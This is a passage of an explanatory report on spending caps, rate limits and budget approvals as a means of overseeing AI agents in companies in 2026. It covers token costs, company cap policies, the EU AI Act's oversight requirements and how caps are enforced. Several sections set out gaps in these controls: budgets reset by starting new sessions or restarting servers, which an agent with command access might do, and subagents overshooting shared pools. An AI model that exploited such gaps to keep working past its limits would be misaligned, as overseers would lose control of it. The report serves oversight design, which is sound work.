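# Spending caps, rate limits and budget approvals as oversight of AI agents inside companies

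## What is being rationed, and what would make a budget a form of oversight?

Spending caps, rate limits and budget approvals limit how much an organisation's people and software can use AI models that it pays for by volume. Companies adopted them in 2026 mostly to hold down costs. The same controls apply to AI agents, which carry out long tasks without a person deciding each step, so a cap may be one of the few things that stops an agent from continuing to work. Whether a cap amounts to oversight depends on what the limit measures, which people or agents it stops, and what anyone learns when it stops them.

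### Tokens, agents and the bill

AI models read and write text in tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates on its *Pricing* page that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper about 125,000. Individuals mostly pay a monthly subscription. Developers and many businesses pay per token, with a higher price for output (the text the model writes) than for input (the text it reads). Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's newer models split the same text into roughly 30 per cent more tokens than its older ones did, so a limit set in tokens can become tighter when a company switches to a newer model.

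In a chat, a person writes a message, the model answers, and the person reads the answer before anything else happens. An agent is a model that works in a loop. The model writes an instruction for a software tool, the program around it runs the tool and sends back the result, and the model responds again. This repeats until the model judges the task finished. Some agents start other agents, called subagents, to do part of the work.

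Anthropic's *Task budgets* documentation gives an example in which a user asks for a security audit of a code repository. The model first writes a command to check the software packages the code depends on, which returns 2,800 tokens. It then searches the code for a risky function, gets 1,200 tokens back, and writes a 6,000-token report. The program resends the entire conversation so far with each request, so the requests grow from about 20 tokens, which is all the user typed, to about 7,800 and then 13,000.

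This resending is the main reason agents use so many more tokens than chat. Suppose each step adds k tokens to the conversation and the model rereads the whole conversation each time. Over n steps, it reads k + 2k + ... + nk = k·n(n+1)/2 tokens. With 2,000 tokens per step and 100 steps, that is 10.1 million tokens, although the conversation itself is only 200,000 tokens long. At $10 per million, the price of the previous model, Fable 5.1, the reading would cost $101. Doubling the steps to 200 roughly quadruples the total, to 40.2 million tokens.

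Few companies pay that much, because providers offer caching: they keep the text that the model has already processed and charge much less to reuse it. For Fable 5.2, storing a million tokens for five minutes costs $10 and rereading them costs $0.20. If the program stores each token once and rereads it from the cache at every later step, the bill looks like this:

| Steps | Tokens read | Without caching, at $8 per million | With caching |
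|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.1 million | $80.80 | $3.98 |
| 200 | 40.2 million | $321.60 | $11.96 |

Caching cuts the cost of reading by about 95 per cent in the 100-step case, but doubling the steps still triples the bill. The saving shrinks if the agent waits too long for a slow test, because the stored text expires and storing it again adds to the bill. The table also leaves out the price of the model's output. If half of the 2,000 tokens at each step were output, they would add $4 over 100 steps, as much as all the cached reading.

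Measurements confirm that agents use far more tokens than chat, but they differ on whether input or output accounts for most of the cost. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models released in 2025 on 500 software problems, four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and input accounted for most of the cost even with caching. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, made 2,700 runs with a newer model, Kimi K3, and found that output was 2.7 per cent of the tokens but 51.1 per cent of the cost. Smékal notes that this split depends on prices and caching; the cache hit rate in those runs was 96.3 per cent. Cost also closely tracked the number of turns in these runs, so the length of a run is probably a better thing to monitor than the split between input and output.

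Bai and colleagues also found that one run could use up to 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task, and that using more tokens did not reliably produce better work. In the runs that used the most, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. Agents also used more tokens on problems that every model failed than on problems that every model solved. The researchers think this is because models cannot reliably recognise a hopeless task and give up. If so, somebody else has to decide when an agent should stop.

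### The kinds of limit, and who is under them

A hard cap automatically refuses further use once spending reaches a set amount. Under Anthropic's *Usage-based Enterprise plans*, if the contract was arranged through the sales team, a user who reaches the cap must wait for the next billing period or for an account owner to raise the cap. A soft limit triggers a warning or a conversation but lets work continue. The alerts in OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* notify selected people that spending has crossed a threshold but don't stop further use.

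Rate limits restrict speed, usually by setting a maximum number of requests or tokens per minute. Anthropic's *Spend Limits API*, which companies use to manage their own caps, accepts 60 requests a minute from each organisation. A program that kept to that pace could still send 86,400 requests in a day, so a rate limit slows a runaway program but does not stop it.

With a budget approval, an authorised person decides whether to allow spending beyond the standard allowance. Typically, an employee whose allowance is running out sends a request, and an administrator grants or refuses it.

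Anthropic's task budget gives the model a running countdown of the tokens it has left, so that the model can pace itself and finish in an orderly way. The model can exceed this budget, which Anthropic describes as "a soft hint, not a hard cap".

Any of these limits can apply to a person, a team, a project or a single run of an agent, and the label may not make clear which. In Anthropic's *Manage groups and group spend limits on Enterprise plans*, for example, a "group limit" is an allowance for each member, so a group of 50 people with a $200 limit can spend $10,000 a month. A single budget for the whole group is a separate, optional setting.

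When a company shares one pool of credits without limiting each person, one heavy user can use up what everyone else was counting on. GitHub's *Budgets for usage-based billing* describes how the credits from every licence for Copilot, its coding assistant, go into one pool for the whole company. Administrators can set budgets for users, organisations, cost centres (accounting units that may stand for a project or a department) and the enterprise. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, say colleagues told them about a student who accidentally used up an entire course's tokens.

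Neither a personal cap nor a pool limits individual agents. An employee with $500 a month may have several agents running, and the cap applies to their combined spending, so it may interrupt the most useful one. A cap on a single run is more exact. In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) gave an Anthropic agent a market-research task and a cap of ten cents. The agent made 11 tool calls, ten of them web searches, and had spent 12 cents when it paused with its work intact. Avilla then raised the cap to $5, and the agent resumed and finished at $1.83. This kind of cap also counts spending by subagents, which matters for a model like Fable 5.2. It has coordinated more than a thousand subagents in Anthropic's tests, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

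### How much an agent does and what it may do

Avilla's agent had unrestricted internet access throughout. Avilla had chosen that setting when creating the agent's working environment, and raising the budget fiftyfold did not change it.

A spending limit restricts how much an agent does, while permissions determine what it may do, such as open particular files, change particular systems, send messages or make payments. Companies often manage the two separately. In Anthropic's enterprise product, administrators with a "Billing" permission can set group spending limits, while those with an "Identity & Access" permission manage the groups and can assign the roles that determine which features members get. Someone can therefore approve a $10,000 budget for a team without knowing what the team's agents can access.

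The number of tokens in an action is a poor guide to its consequences. A command to delete a database might be only 20 tokens long, which would cost less than a tenth of a cent at Fable 5.2's output price. A spending cap is better at stopping problems that take many steps, such as an agent retrying a broken test all night. Permissions don't prevent overspending, since an agent without access to anything important can still run up a large bill.

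### What a person must be able to do

For an AI agent that acts on its own, oversight has to mean that responsible people can know what the agent is doing, judge whether it should be doing it, and stop or correct it in time. In corporate finance, oversight often just means being able to see where the money goes. TechRadar's *Tokenmaxxing*, an August 2026 opinion piece by Marija Nakevska of the spending-software company Pleo, uses the word in roughly this financial sense. It recommends that companies break AI spending down by department, team and budget, which is sensible bookkeeping.

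The European Union's AI Act contains a published standard along these lines. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversee a high-risk AI system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, known as automation bias;
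- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These requirements do not apply yet, because an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. For stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* report. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page. An agent that writes software or market briefs for its own company will often fall outside the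 high-risk category. The list is still a useful description of what overseers need, whether or not the law requires it for a particular agent.

A hard cap most resembles the stop button, but a person presses a stop button after seeing something wrong, while a cap takes effect when spending reaches a set total, whether the work is going well or badly. The cap would not stop an agent that does something alarming after using 5 per cent of its budget. Article 14 therefore suggests four tests for any limit on spending.

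1. Does the limit act before or after the event? An invoice arrives after everything. A hard cap blocks further requests, which is early enough to save most of the money, but whatever the agent did with its earlier requests has already happened. The answer can differ for the bill and for the deleted file.

2. Does it show what the agent did? A spending total on its own shows very little. An unusually high one could mean a hard problem, an agent going in circles or just a thin set of instructions: Smékal found that cutting a full task description down to a bare statement of what the user wanted raised spending by about 30 per cent. Better evidence often exists elsewhere. The agent software that Anthropic supplies to developers emits a message for each response and tool result as the agent works, and a closing record with the cost and whether the run hit a limit. Somebody still has to look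 at them.

3. Does a responsible person decide anything? Nobody does when a cap refuses a request automatically. An approval puts a person in the process, though perhaps not a well-informed one. Anthropic's system shows the administrator the employee's current limit and spending to date, and its documentation suggests that companies could have a program approve requests from people whose limits are still low. OpenAI's standard process adds a written justification. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium site, makes the wider point with a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation: six months later, could the organisation show what the clinician saw at the time? An administrator who saw only a sum of money has not reviewed the agent's work.

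4. Can the agent or its user continue by other means? A blocked employee may have a personal account. There are gaps inside company systems as well. When Claude works in a shared Slack channel, Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise consumption guide* explains, the cost goes to the organisation's balance, so limits on users and groups do not cap it and administrators have to set a separate one. In the agent software made by Docker, a budget covers one session. Starting a new session brings a fresh budget, and restarting the server resets the count even if the old conversation then resumes. An engineer could do that by accident, and so, possibly, could an agent with permission to run commands on the same machine.

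## Why did companies begin to cap AI use in 2026, and what rules did they choose?

Companies began to cap AI use in 2026 because their bills grew much faster than they had budgeted for. Employees had started giving long tasks to agents, while model providers were replacing flat subscriptions with charges per token. Several of these companies had spent the previous months pressing staff to use more AI. Most of the new rules limit what a person or a department may spend, or which models they may use. None of the rules in the cases below sets a limit for a single run of an agent.

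### Rewarding heavy use

In early 2026, some technology companies treated high token use as a sign of a productive employee, which people in the industry call "tokenmaxxing". Uber urged employees to use AI tools as much as possible, particularly Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and ranked its software engineers by usage, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*.

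Meta told its staff in 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" of their work in 2026. In January it redesigned its performance reviews to give the highest performers much larger bonuses. One employee independently built a dashboard named Claudeonomics, after Claude, which ranked the 250 heaviest token users among more than 85,000 employees and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that usage on the dashboard passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that the top user accounted for 281 billion.

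The top user averaged about 108,000 tokens a second for a month, faster than anyone can read or type, which takes many agents working at once. Munis estimates that user's tokens cost more than $1.4 million, assuming $5 per million tokens. *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers from The Pragmatic Engineer, estimates that the whole company's usage over those 30 days would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, which implies about $15 per million tokens. At Munis's price, the total would be about $300 million. Meta probably paid less than either total because of caching.

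Developers at Meta told The Pragmatic Engineer that many colleagues ran an internal agent that used huge numbers of tokens "for little to no outcome". They described the top-ranked users' work as throwaway, and said this was obvious to any colleague who opened those users' stored prompts. Meta therefore already had better evidence of what its agents were doing in these prompts than in the number on the dashboard.

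The Information, a technology news site, reported on Claudeonomics in early April. The employee took it down two days later, saying its data had leaked, and Meta said it had not asked for the removal. Meta's leaders were sending mixed messages at the time. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, said of an engineer who was spending the equivalent of a salary on tokens, "Keep doing it. No limit." But in an April memo, he told staff that "token usage alone is not a measure of impact of any kind", according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI*, which reproduces much of The Information's later reporting.

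Amazon had a similar problem with Kirorank, a dashboard that scored employees' activity on its coding platform, Kiro. Amazon wanted more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI, and some gave agents pointless tasks to raise their ranking. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, which draws on the Financial Times, quotes senior vice president Dave Treadwell asking staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Amazon shut the dashboard down on 29 May. It told Fortune (2026) that Kirorank was a beta version that only some employees had used, and that the company counts tokens to understand its costs and discourages using them to measure developers' productivity. Shutting it down removed a reason to waste tokens but did not limit how many any employee or agent could use.

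### Agents, and the end of the flat fee

*'We created a monster'*, a June 2026 report in the Financial Times, gives two causes for the rising bills. Workers were moving from chatbots to agents, and providers including Anthropic and OpenAI had switched some services from flat subscriptions to billing by the token. Cisco's president told the newspaper that a company might have 10, 100 or even 1,000 agents for every human, and that "they just keep working".

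If an agent runs all night, the provider bears the cost under a flat subscription, but the employer bears it under token billing. In *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, Willison (2026), a software developer, reports using about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from each of Anthropic and OpenAI on individual subscriptions that cost $100 each. Companies as large as Uber can no longer buy such plans.

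Workato, a software company with 1,300 employees, had been using agents since the summer of 2025. Anthropic moved it to token pricing in May 2026. "Our spend went up 7x the first day," its chief information officer, Carter Busse, told the Financial Times. Employees are unlikely to have done seven times as much work that day, so most of the increase must have come from the pricing. The effect of pricing is harder to isolate at most other companies, because their use of agents was growing in the same months that their billing changed.

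Spending on tokens rose even as they became cheaper. Rogelberg cites a brief by the consultancy Bain, which found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number of tokens consumed grew by 450 per cent. Half the price for 5.5 times the tokens means spending rose to about 2.75 times its earlier level.

The timing of annual budgets made the problem worse. Willison points out that Uber would have set its 2026 budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. The Pragmatic Engineer gathered details from 15 companies and reported that spending on agents had "exploded" within two to three months. Leaked messages and dashboards in 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* show that AI spending tripled to more than $15 million a month in at least one case.

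### Caps on what a person may spend

Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget by April. In response, it capped each employee's spending on each AI coding tool at $1,500 a month, Bloomberg reported in June (Lung, 2026, *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget*). The cap covers only agentic coding software, such as Claude Code and Cursor. Employees can follow their usage on a dashboard and ask permission to exceed the cap.

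Spending on one tool does not reduce the allowance for another. An engineer who uses two tools can spend up to $36,000 a year, which Willison compares with the median pay of $330,000 for Uber's software engineers in the United States. Some later accounts describe the limit as $1,500 per employee, which understates how much an engineer's agents can spend.

In August Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said that wider use of AI had not raised costs, and that this was "not because we've restricted access". Naga credited better caching, a different default model, efficiency tests of new models, and showing engineers the hourly cost of their usage. But the cap had already been in force for months, and Rogelberg notes that Naga did not say whether Uber was using more or less computing than before. Outsiders can't tell how much of the saving came from the cap.

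Walmart capped employees' use of Code Puppy, an agent it developed in-house to help with tasks from spreadsheets to presentations. Employees used to have unlimited tokens for it and now get a set amount, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Walmart caps usage of an AI tool for employees after high demand* (Kang, 2026). Staff can also use Claude and ChatGPT, so someone who runs out of Code Puppy tokens may switch to one of those.

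Salesforce, which sells business software, set its limits by role. Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026) describes a memo by the chief operating officer, Miguel Milano, reported by Business Insider. The memo allows $1,000 a month for technical sales roles, $500 for technical roles in customer success and services, and $100 for non-technical sales staff. Managers must approve anything above those limits. Milano wrote that some people had been spending thousands of dollars a month, although even heavy users typically spent less than $100. A pilot team stayed well under budget by its second month "with no drop in output", but the memo's account of the pilot does not specify how Salesforce measured output.

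The memo covers sales, customer success and services, but not the people who probably run the most agents. Chief executive Marc Benioff said in May that Salesforce would probably spend $300 million on Anthropic's models in 2026, mostly for coding. A spokesperson told Business Insider that the company has no companywide individual budgets and lets team leaders decide. In countries with works councils, which represent employees, Salesforce's managers see only pooled spending, so they could see that a team's costs had jumped but not whose agent was responsible.

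Companies were still tightening caps on individual employees' AI spending in the autumn. Apple cut the daily allowance of some engineers from $300 to $200 in October, according to *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026). *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap* (Tilo, 2026) also reported the reduction. According to Business Insider, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase caps some staff at $500 to $5,000 a week, and the bank JPMorgan caps some Claude Code users at $2,000 a month.

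The period of a cap matters as much as the amount when an agent is left running. Suppose an agent spends $20 an hour without a break, its user spends nothing else, and the software enforces each cap exactly. Over four weeks within one billing month, the caps would work like this:

| Cap | Hours until the agent first stops | Most it could spend in four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, non-technical sales staff: $100 a month | 5 | $100 |
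| Apple, some engineers: $200 a day | 10 | $5,600 |
| Coinbase, lowest: $500 a week | 25 | $2,000 |
| Salesforce, technical sales staff: $1,000 a month | 50 | $1,000 |
| Uber, each coding tool: $1,500 a month | 75 | $1,500 |
| JPMorgan, some Claude Code users: $2,000 a month | 100 | $2,000 |
| Coinbase, highest: $5,000 a week | never | $13,440 |

Apple's daily allowance would stop this agent within half a day, giving its user an early chance to notice a problem. But if the agent restarts each morning, in four weeks it can spend almost four times what Uber's cap permits. Coinbase's highest cap would never stop it, because a full week at $20 an hour costs only $3,360. Ten such agents under one user would use up each cap ten times as fast.

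### Shared pools and cheaper models

Since July 2026, each Microsoft division has had an AI token budget, as The Next Web's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets* (2026) reports, citing an internal email first published by 404 Media. Some employees were spending $10,000 to $28,000 a month, against a median of $300, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use after one worker spent $28,000*. A division's budget is a weak limit on any one agent, because even $28,000 may be a small part of what thousands of employees spend. Microsoft also gave employees a dashboard of their own usage, where they are more likely to notice that an agent has been running too long.

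According to the same email, Microsoft had switched its default internal model to a cheaper one from OpenAI. Workato's Busse also encourages staff to default to Anthropic's older and cheaper models. A cheaper default lowers the bill without reducing the work agents do. It can even let them do more, because if the new model costs half as much per token, the same dollar cap buys twice as many tokens.

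Citi went further and disabled some models. The bank had moved from a flat subscription to usage billing in June, with employees sharing one pool of tokens. It first asked them to choose less powerful models unless they needed the stronger ones. On 24 June it disabled Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which an internal email described as "the primary driver of elevated enterprise consumption". 404 Media obtained the email, and Nolan (2026) recounts the details in *Major Companies Throttle Employee AI Access as Costs Exceed Budgets*. Citi recommended GPT-5.3-Codex for simple questions and writing code, and suggested keeping stronger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 for decisions about how to structure software.

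Switching off a model affects agents more directly than the other rules do, because an agent on a weaker model may fail at tasks that a stronger one could finish. That could reduce the harm an agent can do, or it could lead to more mistakes. Citi chose which models to switch off by how many credits they used, so its decision doesn't show that anyone had assessed either possibility. The remaining models could still run until the pool ran out.

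### Companies without a cap

Some companies chose not to limit spending. An engineering leader at Databricks, which sells data and AI software, said its engineers still had an unlimited AI budget, according to The Next Web's June article *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’*.

Meta had no token caps as of mid-July, as Drecksler (2026) notes in *Meta’s Adam Mosseri says the company may need to cap AI token*, although several news reports list it among the companies that were cutting back. The Information (2026) reported on 12 June that Meta planned to impose token limits. A memo to about 6,000 staff described an internal platform, AI Gateway, that would track usage and spending in real time and send automated alerts about unusual spikes. Meta expected to move towards budgets and "allocation decisions" in 2027, according to the timetable Parekh quotes. In July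 Adam Mosseri, who heads Instagram, said Meta might need to cap each engineer's tokens within a year or two.

Meta's plan could be more useful than a monthly cap for overseeing agents, because an alert about a sudden spike can reach someone on the first day of a problem, while a generous cap may take weeks to have any effect. The alert only helps if someone then checks the agent's work, but the memo's published passages are mostly about forecasting costs, planning computing capacity and negotiating with vendors.

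### How typical were these companies?

*TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026), published in June, gives a wider view than the news reports. It describes conversations with more than 50 companies, held over Slack, by phone and at a Databricks conference. Huang, Brookhart and Patel write for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on AI spending to investors and companies.

Most of the companies had a hard cap, but the amount varied. One of the three largest aerospace and defence manufacturers in the United States allowed $250 a month per employee, and a large pharmaceutical company allowed $500. The software company Workday and the payments company Stripe allowed about $2,000. A few companies preferred soft limits, and individual allowances could reach tens of thousands of dollars a month. At many of the companies, most employees used far less than their limit, but when the aerospace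 company introduced its cap, some heavy users spent the month's $250 in four days.

Huang and colleagues also cite Anthropic's documentation, which puts average spending on Claude Code at $150 to $250 a month per developer. Uber's cap is six to ten times that. A developer with average spending could therefore leave an agent running by mistake and waste more than $1,000 before the cap stopped it.

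Exceptions can matter more than the standard allowance. A travel-technology company in the survey has 1,500 employees and spends a little under $10 million a year on AI. Most employees get $200 a month by default. If all 1,500 spent the full $200, the total would be $3.6 million a year. So unless the default was recently much higher, well over half of the company's spending comes from people with raised allowances, and approving those exceptions gives more influence over its agents than setting the default cap.

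One of the three largest US airlines budgets for tokens by project. Its finance team sets aside a share of each project's expected revenue for costs such as travel and contractors, and that share must now cover tokens too. Of all the rules in the survey, this comes closest to capping spending on a single piece of work, since an agent on one project cannot use up another project's budget. But a project may run many agents, and its budget depends on expected revenue, which has little to do with how much an agent needs or what damage it could do.

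Huang and colleagues consider the Uber and Meta stories overstated. In their view, those companies overspent because of "poor incentives and lax oversight", which they did not find elsewhere. They support this with data from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software. Ramp's median customer spends $136 per employee a year on AI, while the customer at the 90th percentile spends about $7,300 and the one at the 99th almost $90,000. The typical company may spend even less than Ramp's median customer, because Ramp's customers are more enthusiastic about technology than most companies. A monthly cap of $1,500 would affect almost no one at a company that spends $136 per employee a year.

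The Ramp figures are good evidence that few companies spend like Meta, but the survey is weaker evidence about how companies manage their spending. People who attend an AI conference are not a representative sample, and the published account uses "most" and "a subset" instead of counts. SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its article advertises its spending model and predicts that AI budgets face no material risk in the second half of 2026. Apple, Salesforce and the consultancy Accenture all tightened their rules after the survey. Accenture's memo offered $29 a month of central funding for Claude, though Waterschoot (2026), in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*, notes that the company denies setting a firm limit. Extreme overspending may have been rare, but companies other than the most famous overspenders also rationed AI use.

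### The reasons companies gave

None of these companies publicly gave safety as a reason for its limits. Uber's spokesperson told Lung that the cap was a way to "responsibly encourage agentic AI adoption and experimentation at scale". Walmart's spokesman said the company wanted employees to use AI in ways that create value. Citi's email was about credits, and Salesforce told managers in a memo to treat tokens like travel and entertainment expenses. Uber's cap does apply only to agentic coding tools, but those are the tools that had used up its budget.

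Meta's June memo comes closest to the language of oversight, with its complaint that "individuals and teams have limited visibility into and control over how they use AI". But the preceding sentence is about spending billions of dollars on internal AI use, and the remedies are budgets, spending alerts and a central dashboard.

The aerospace company capped AI spending not only to control costs but also because its managers believed that larger budgets would encourage employees to automate tasks they should not automate at all, such as writing emails. Huang and colleagues call this naive. A spending cap is a poor way to enforce a judgement about what AI should do, because a short email costs very little to generate, while a difficult engineering analysis that the company wants could use up the whole allowance.

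Meta had at least one possible safety reason to limit AI use. A developer there told The Pragmatic Engineer that careless use of AI to generate code appeared to have caused some of the company's outages, and that one of the engineers responsible seemed to care more about producing a lot of code than about its quality.

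## How does a spending cap stop an agent, step by step?

A spending cap stops an agent by blocking its next request to the model, because the agent cannot take another step until the model responds. How much an agent can spend beyond its limit depends on whether the software counts the cost of a request before or after sending the request, which requests it covers, and how up to date its figures are.

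### One request under a cap

The most careful caps set money aside before each request. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested one of these against several common alternatives. Suppose that an agent using Claude Fable 5.2 has $0.50 left of a $5 cap, and ignore caching for simplicity. One request then goes as follows:

1. The program that runs the agent estimates the most that the request could cost. The conversation is 20,000 tokens long and the program allows a response of up to 5,000 tokens, so at $8 and $40 per million tokens the maximum is $0.16 + $0.20 = $0.36.
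2. The program reserves $0.36, which leaves $0.14 for anything else that happens in the meantime.
3. It sends the request, and the model writes a response of 1,500 tokens.
4. The provider returns the response along with the number of tokens it will bill for. The actual cost is $0.22.
5. The program settles the account by putting back the unused $0.14, so $0.28 remains.
6. The agent runs a tool, which adds 500 tokens to the conversation. The next request could cost up to $0.376. That is more than $0.28, so the program refuses to send it and the agent stops.

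The refused request would have cost about $0.24 if the model had again written 1,500 tokens, so the agent stopped when it could probably have afforded another step. Khan saw the same thing in a live trial with 40 small tasks and a cap of five cents. The program spent 4.04 cents completing 22 tasks and refused the other 18. Each completed task cost about 0.18 cents, but the program reserved roughly one cent per task, and the remaining 0.96 cents was not enough.

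How much of the reserved money goes unused depends on how well the program can predict the bill. Khan's default method estimates the number of input tokens from the length of the text and adds a safety margin. Over 5,190 requests, it reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, though the median was 2.5 times. Asking the provider for an exact token count beforehand brings this down to between 1.0 and 1.1 times, but adds about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each request, or three to six minutes for an agent that makes 200 requests.

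Reasoning models make the cost of a call much harder to predict. Before answering, they write out intermediate reasoning, which the provider bills as output but may not show to the user. Khan puts this hidden text at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer. At Fable 5.2's output price, a 500-token answer costs $0.02, but 50 times as much reasoning would add $1. A reservation based on the visible answer could therefore be far too small.

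Khan also reports that a program's limit on output tokens does not cover hidden reasoning. If so, even a reservation for the longest permitted response could be too small. Where a provider's limit does include the reasoning, the reservation is large enough, but it has to allow for the longest reasoning the model might produce, so most of it will usually go unused. For models with hidden reasoning, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's setting for how much a model may reason, with the advance estimate as a backup.

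Settlement depends on the provider reporting the right amount. When someone cancels a response halfway, for example, the final usage report may never arrive. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions at each of several levels of under-reporting. With accurate reports, no session exceeded the cap. When the provider reported half of the true usage, 666 did. When it reported a fifth, all of them did, by an average of 138 per cent. Checking the count against the provider's bill every three requests cut that average to 23 per cent. A program can also ignore usage reports and never put back the unused part of a reservation, but then it stops its agents much sooner.

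A refused request stops the model, but a program that the agent has already launched on a server no longer needs the model and can keep running. When a spend cap takes effect on Google's cloud platform, computing and storage already in use stay active and continue to cost money, according to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*. An agent that reaches its cap halfway through moving a database will leave the database half-moved, which is not the safe state that Article 14 calls for.

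### How far past the cap can spending go?

With simpler caps, the software reserves nothing. It adds up what the agent has already used and refuses new requests once the total reaches the cap. The session budget that Avilla used works this way. In an example from Anthropic's *Session budgets*, a session with a 50-cent cap pauses after spending 53 cents, because its last request began while the total was still below 50. Anthropic still lets people answer questions that were pending when the session paused, so someone can approve a file deletion that the agent had already requested.

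The possible overshoot grows with the number of requests in progress. Let B be the cap, c the most that one request can cost, and m the largest number of requests that can run at once. The software starts a new request only while the finished requests have cost less than B in total. When it starts the last one, at most m requests are in progress, including that one, and together they can cost up to m·c. Total spending stays below B + m·c but can come very close to it.

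The overshoot hardly matters with a single agent. But with 1,000 subagents, each making a request that costs up to $0.36, a $10 cap could let through almost $370. Anthropic describes the same bound as "one model request per thread", where a thread is the conversation of one agent or subagent. Reserving money before each request removes the overshoot, provided that no request costs more than its reservation. If the cost of finished requests plus outstanding reservations never exceeds B, the final bill can't exceed B either.

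Khan compared the two approaches under a two-cent cap, on a task in which an agent keeps retrying a failed step. Five common set-ups went over the cap in all 30 runs, while the version with reservations never did. It also stayed within the cap in 160 more runs, in which Khan varied how random the model's responses were.

Three of the five set-ups limited the number of steps or turns instead of money. In a similar test with a cap of about half a cent, such limits let spending reach almost 14 times the cap, because some models write much more per step than others. The other two set-ups tracked money, but they checked it after each request and so let one request too many through.

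Delays in the spending figures let agents exceed a cap by more. If a group of agents spends s dollars an hour and the figures arrive d hours late, the agents spend another s·d dollars before the cap takes effect, on top of the cost of any requests still in progress. According to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, project caps in AI Studio, the company's service for developers, have a delay of about ten minutes, and users pay for any excess. In ten minutes, one agent spending $20 an hour would spend $3.33, and 100 such agents would spend $333.

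Google's cloud spend caps use a quick estimate of costs where Google can produce one. For other services, the caps rely on actual costs, which usually appear within a day but sometimes take longer. In a day, the same 100 agents would spend $48,000. Google Cloud advises customers to set the cap slightly below the most they are willing to pay. That is reasonable for a ten-minute delay but would not help much with a day-long one.

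A cap on one run also does not limit the number of runs. With Anthropic's service, a company can attach a session budget to a deployment, which starts sessions automatically, such as on a schedule. Each new session gets the full amount, so a deployment with a $20 budget that starts a run every hour can spend $480 a day. The company must choose the budget in advance, because Anthropic does not let anyone add one to a session that began without it. Someone who notices an uncapped session overspending can still interrupt it.

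### Subagents that share a budget

Suppose an agent has $10 left and starts three subagents at the same moment. The program checks the budget for each one, finds $10 every time, and lets it begin work that will cost $6. Together they spend $18. Each check was correct, but all three took place before any of the spending was added to the total.

The remedy is an atomic reservation, in which the program checks the balance and deducts from it in a single step that nothing can interrupt. The first subagent reserves $6, which leaves $4. The other two need $6 each, so the program refuses them. Programmers usually do this with a lock, which makes each subagent wait until the program has updated the balance for the previous one.

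Khan reproduced the problem with three subagents that each spent 23 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent) against a shared cap of 60. Without a lock, all three went ahead in all 30 runs, spending a total of 69 units each time. With a lock, no run exceeded the cap. Khan chose a setting that makes a model's output almost identical each time, so the 30 runs are closer to one demonstration than to 30 separate observations.

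The lock worked, but it left much of the budget unspent. Each subagent had to reserve 31 units, so only one fitted under the cap of 60, although two could have finished for 46. Dividing the budget in advance worked even less well, because each subagent got only 20 units and none could run. With a cap of 100, each got 33 and all three finished.

An agent that works alone and makes one request at a time cannot have this problem. In Khan's single-agent test, a four-line counter written in Python stayed within the cap in all 30 runs, as did Khan's own program, which has about 1,180 lines. The longer program has an advantage only when several agents share a budget. Khan wrote it in Rust, a language whose compiler can reject code that copies a budget or spends it twice, so a programmer can't cause an overrun by forgetting a lock. But none of the 21 agent projects Khan surveyed uses Rust, and Python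 has no equivalent check.

A shared pool also leaves it to chance which subagent stops. In Anthropic's sessions, all threads draw on one budget and have no caps of their own. When four subagents shared a five-cent pool in one of Khan's trials, the program served requests in the order they arrived, regardless of which subagent's work was most useful or which most needed stopping. The subagents got 11, 4, 6 and 2 requests through.

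### Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, make the budget one term of an agreement that also describes the task. They write a contract as C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ), where:

- I is the input that the agent receives;
- O is the output it must produce, including a minimum quality;
- S is the set of skills and tools it may use;
- R is the set of resource limits, for example on tokens, web searches and money;
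- T is the starting time and the maximum duration;
- Φ is the set of conditions for success, each with a weight;
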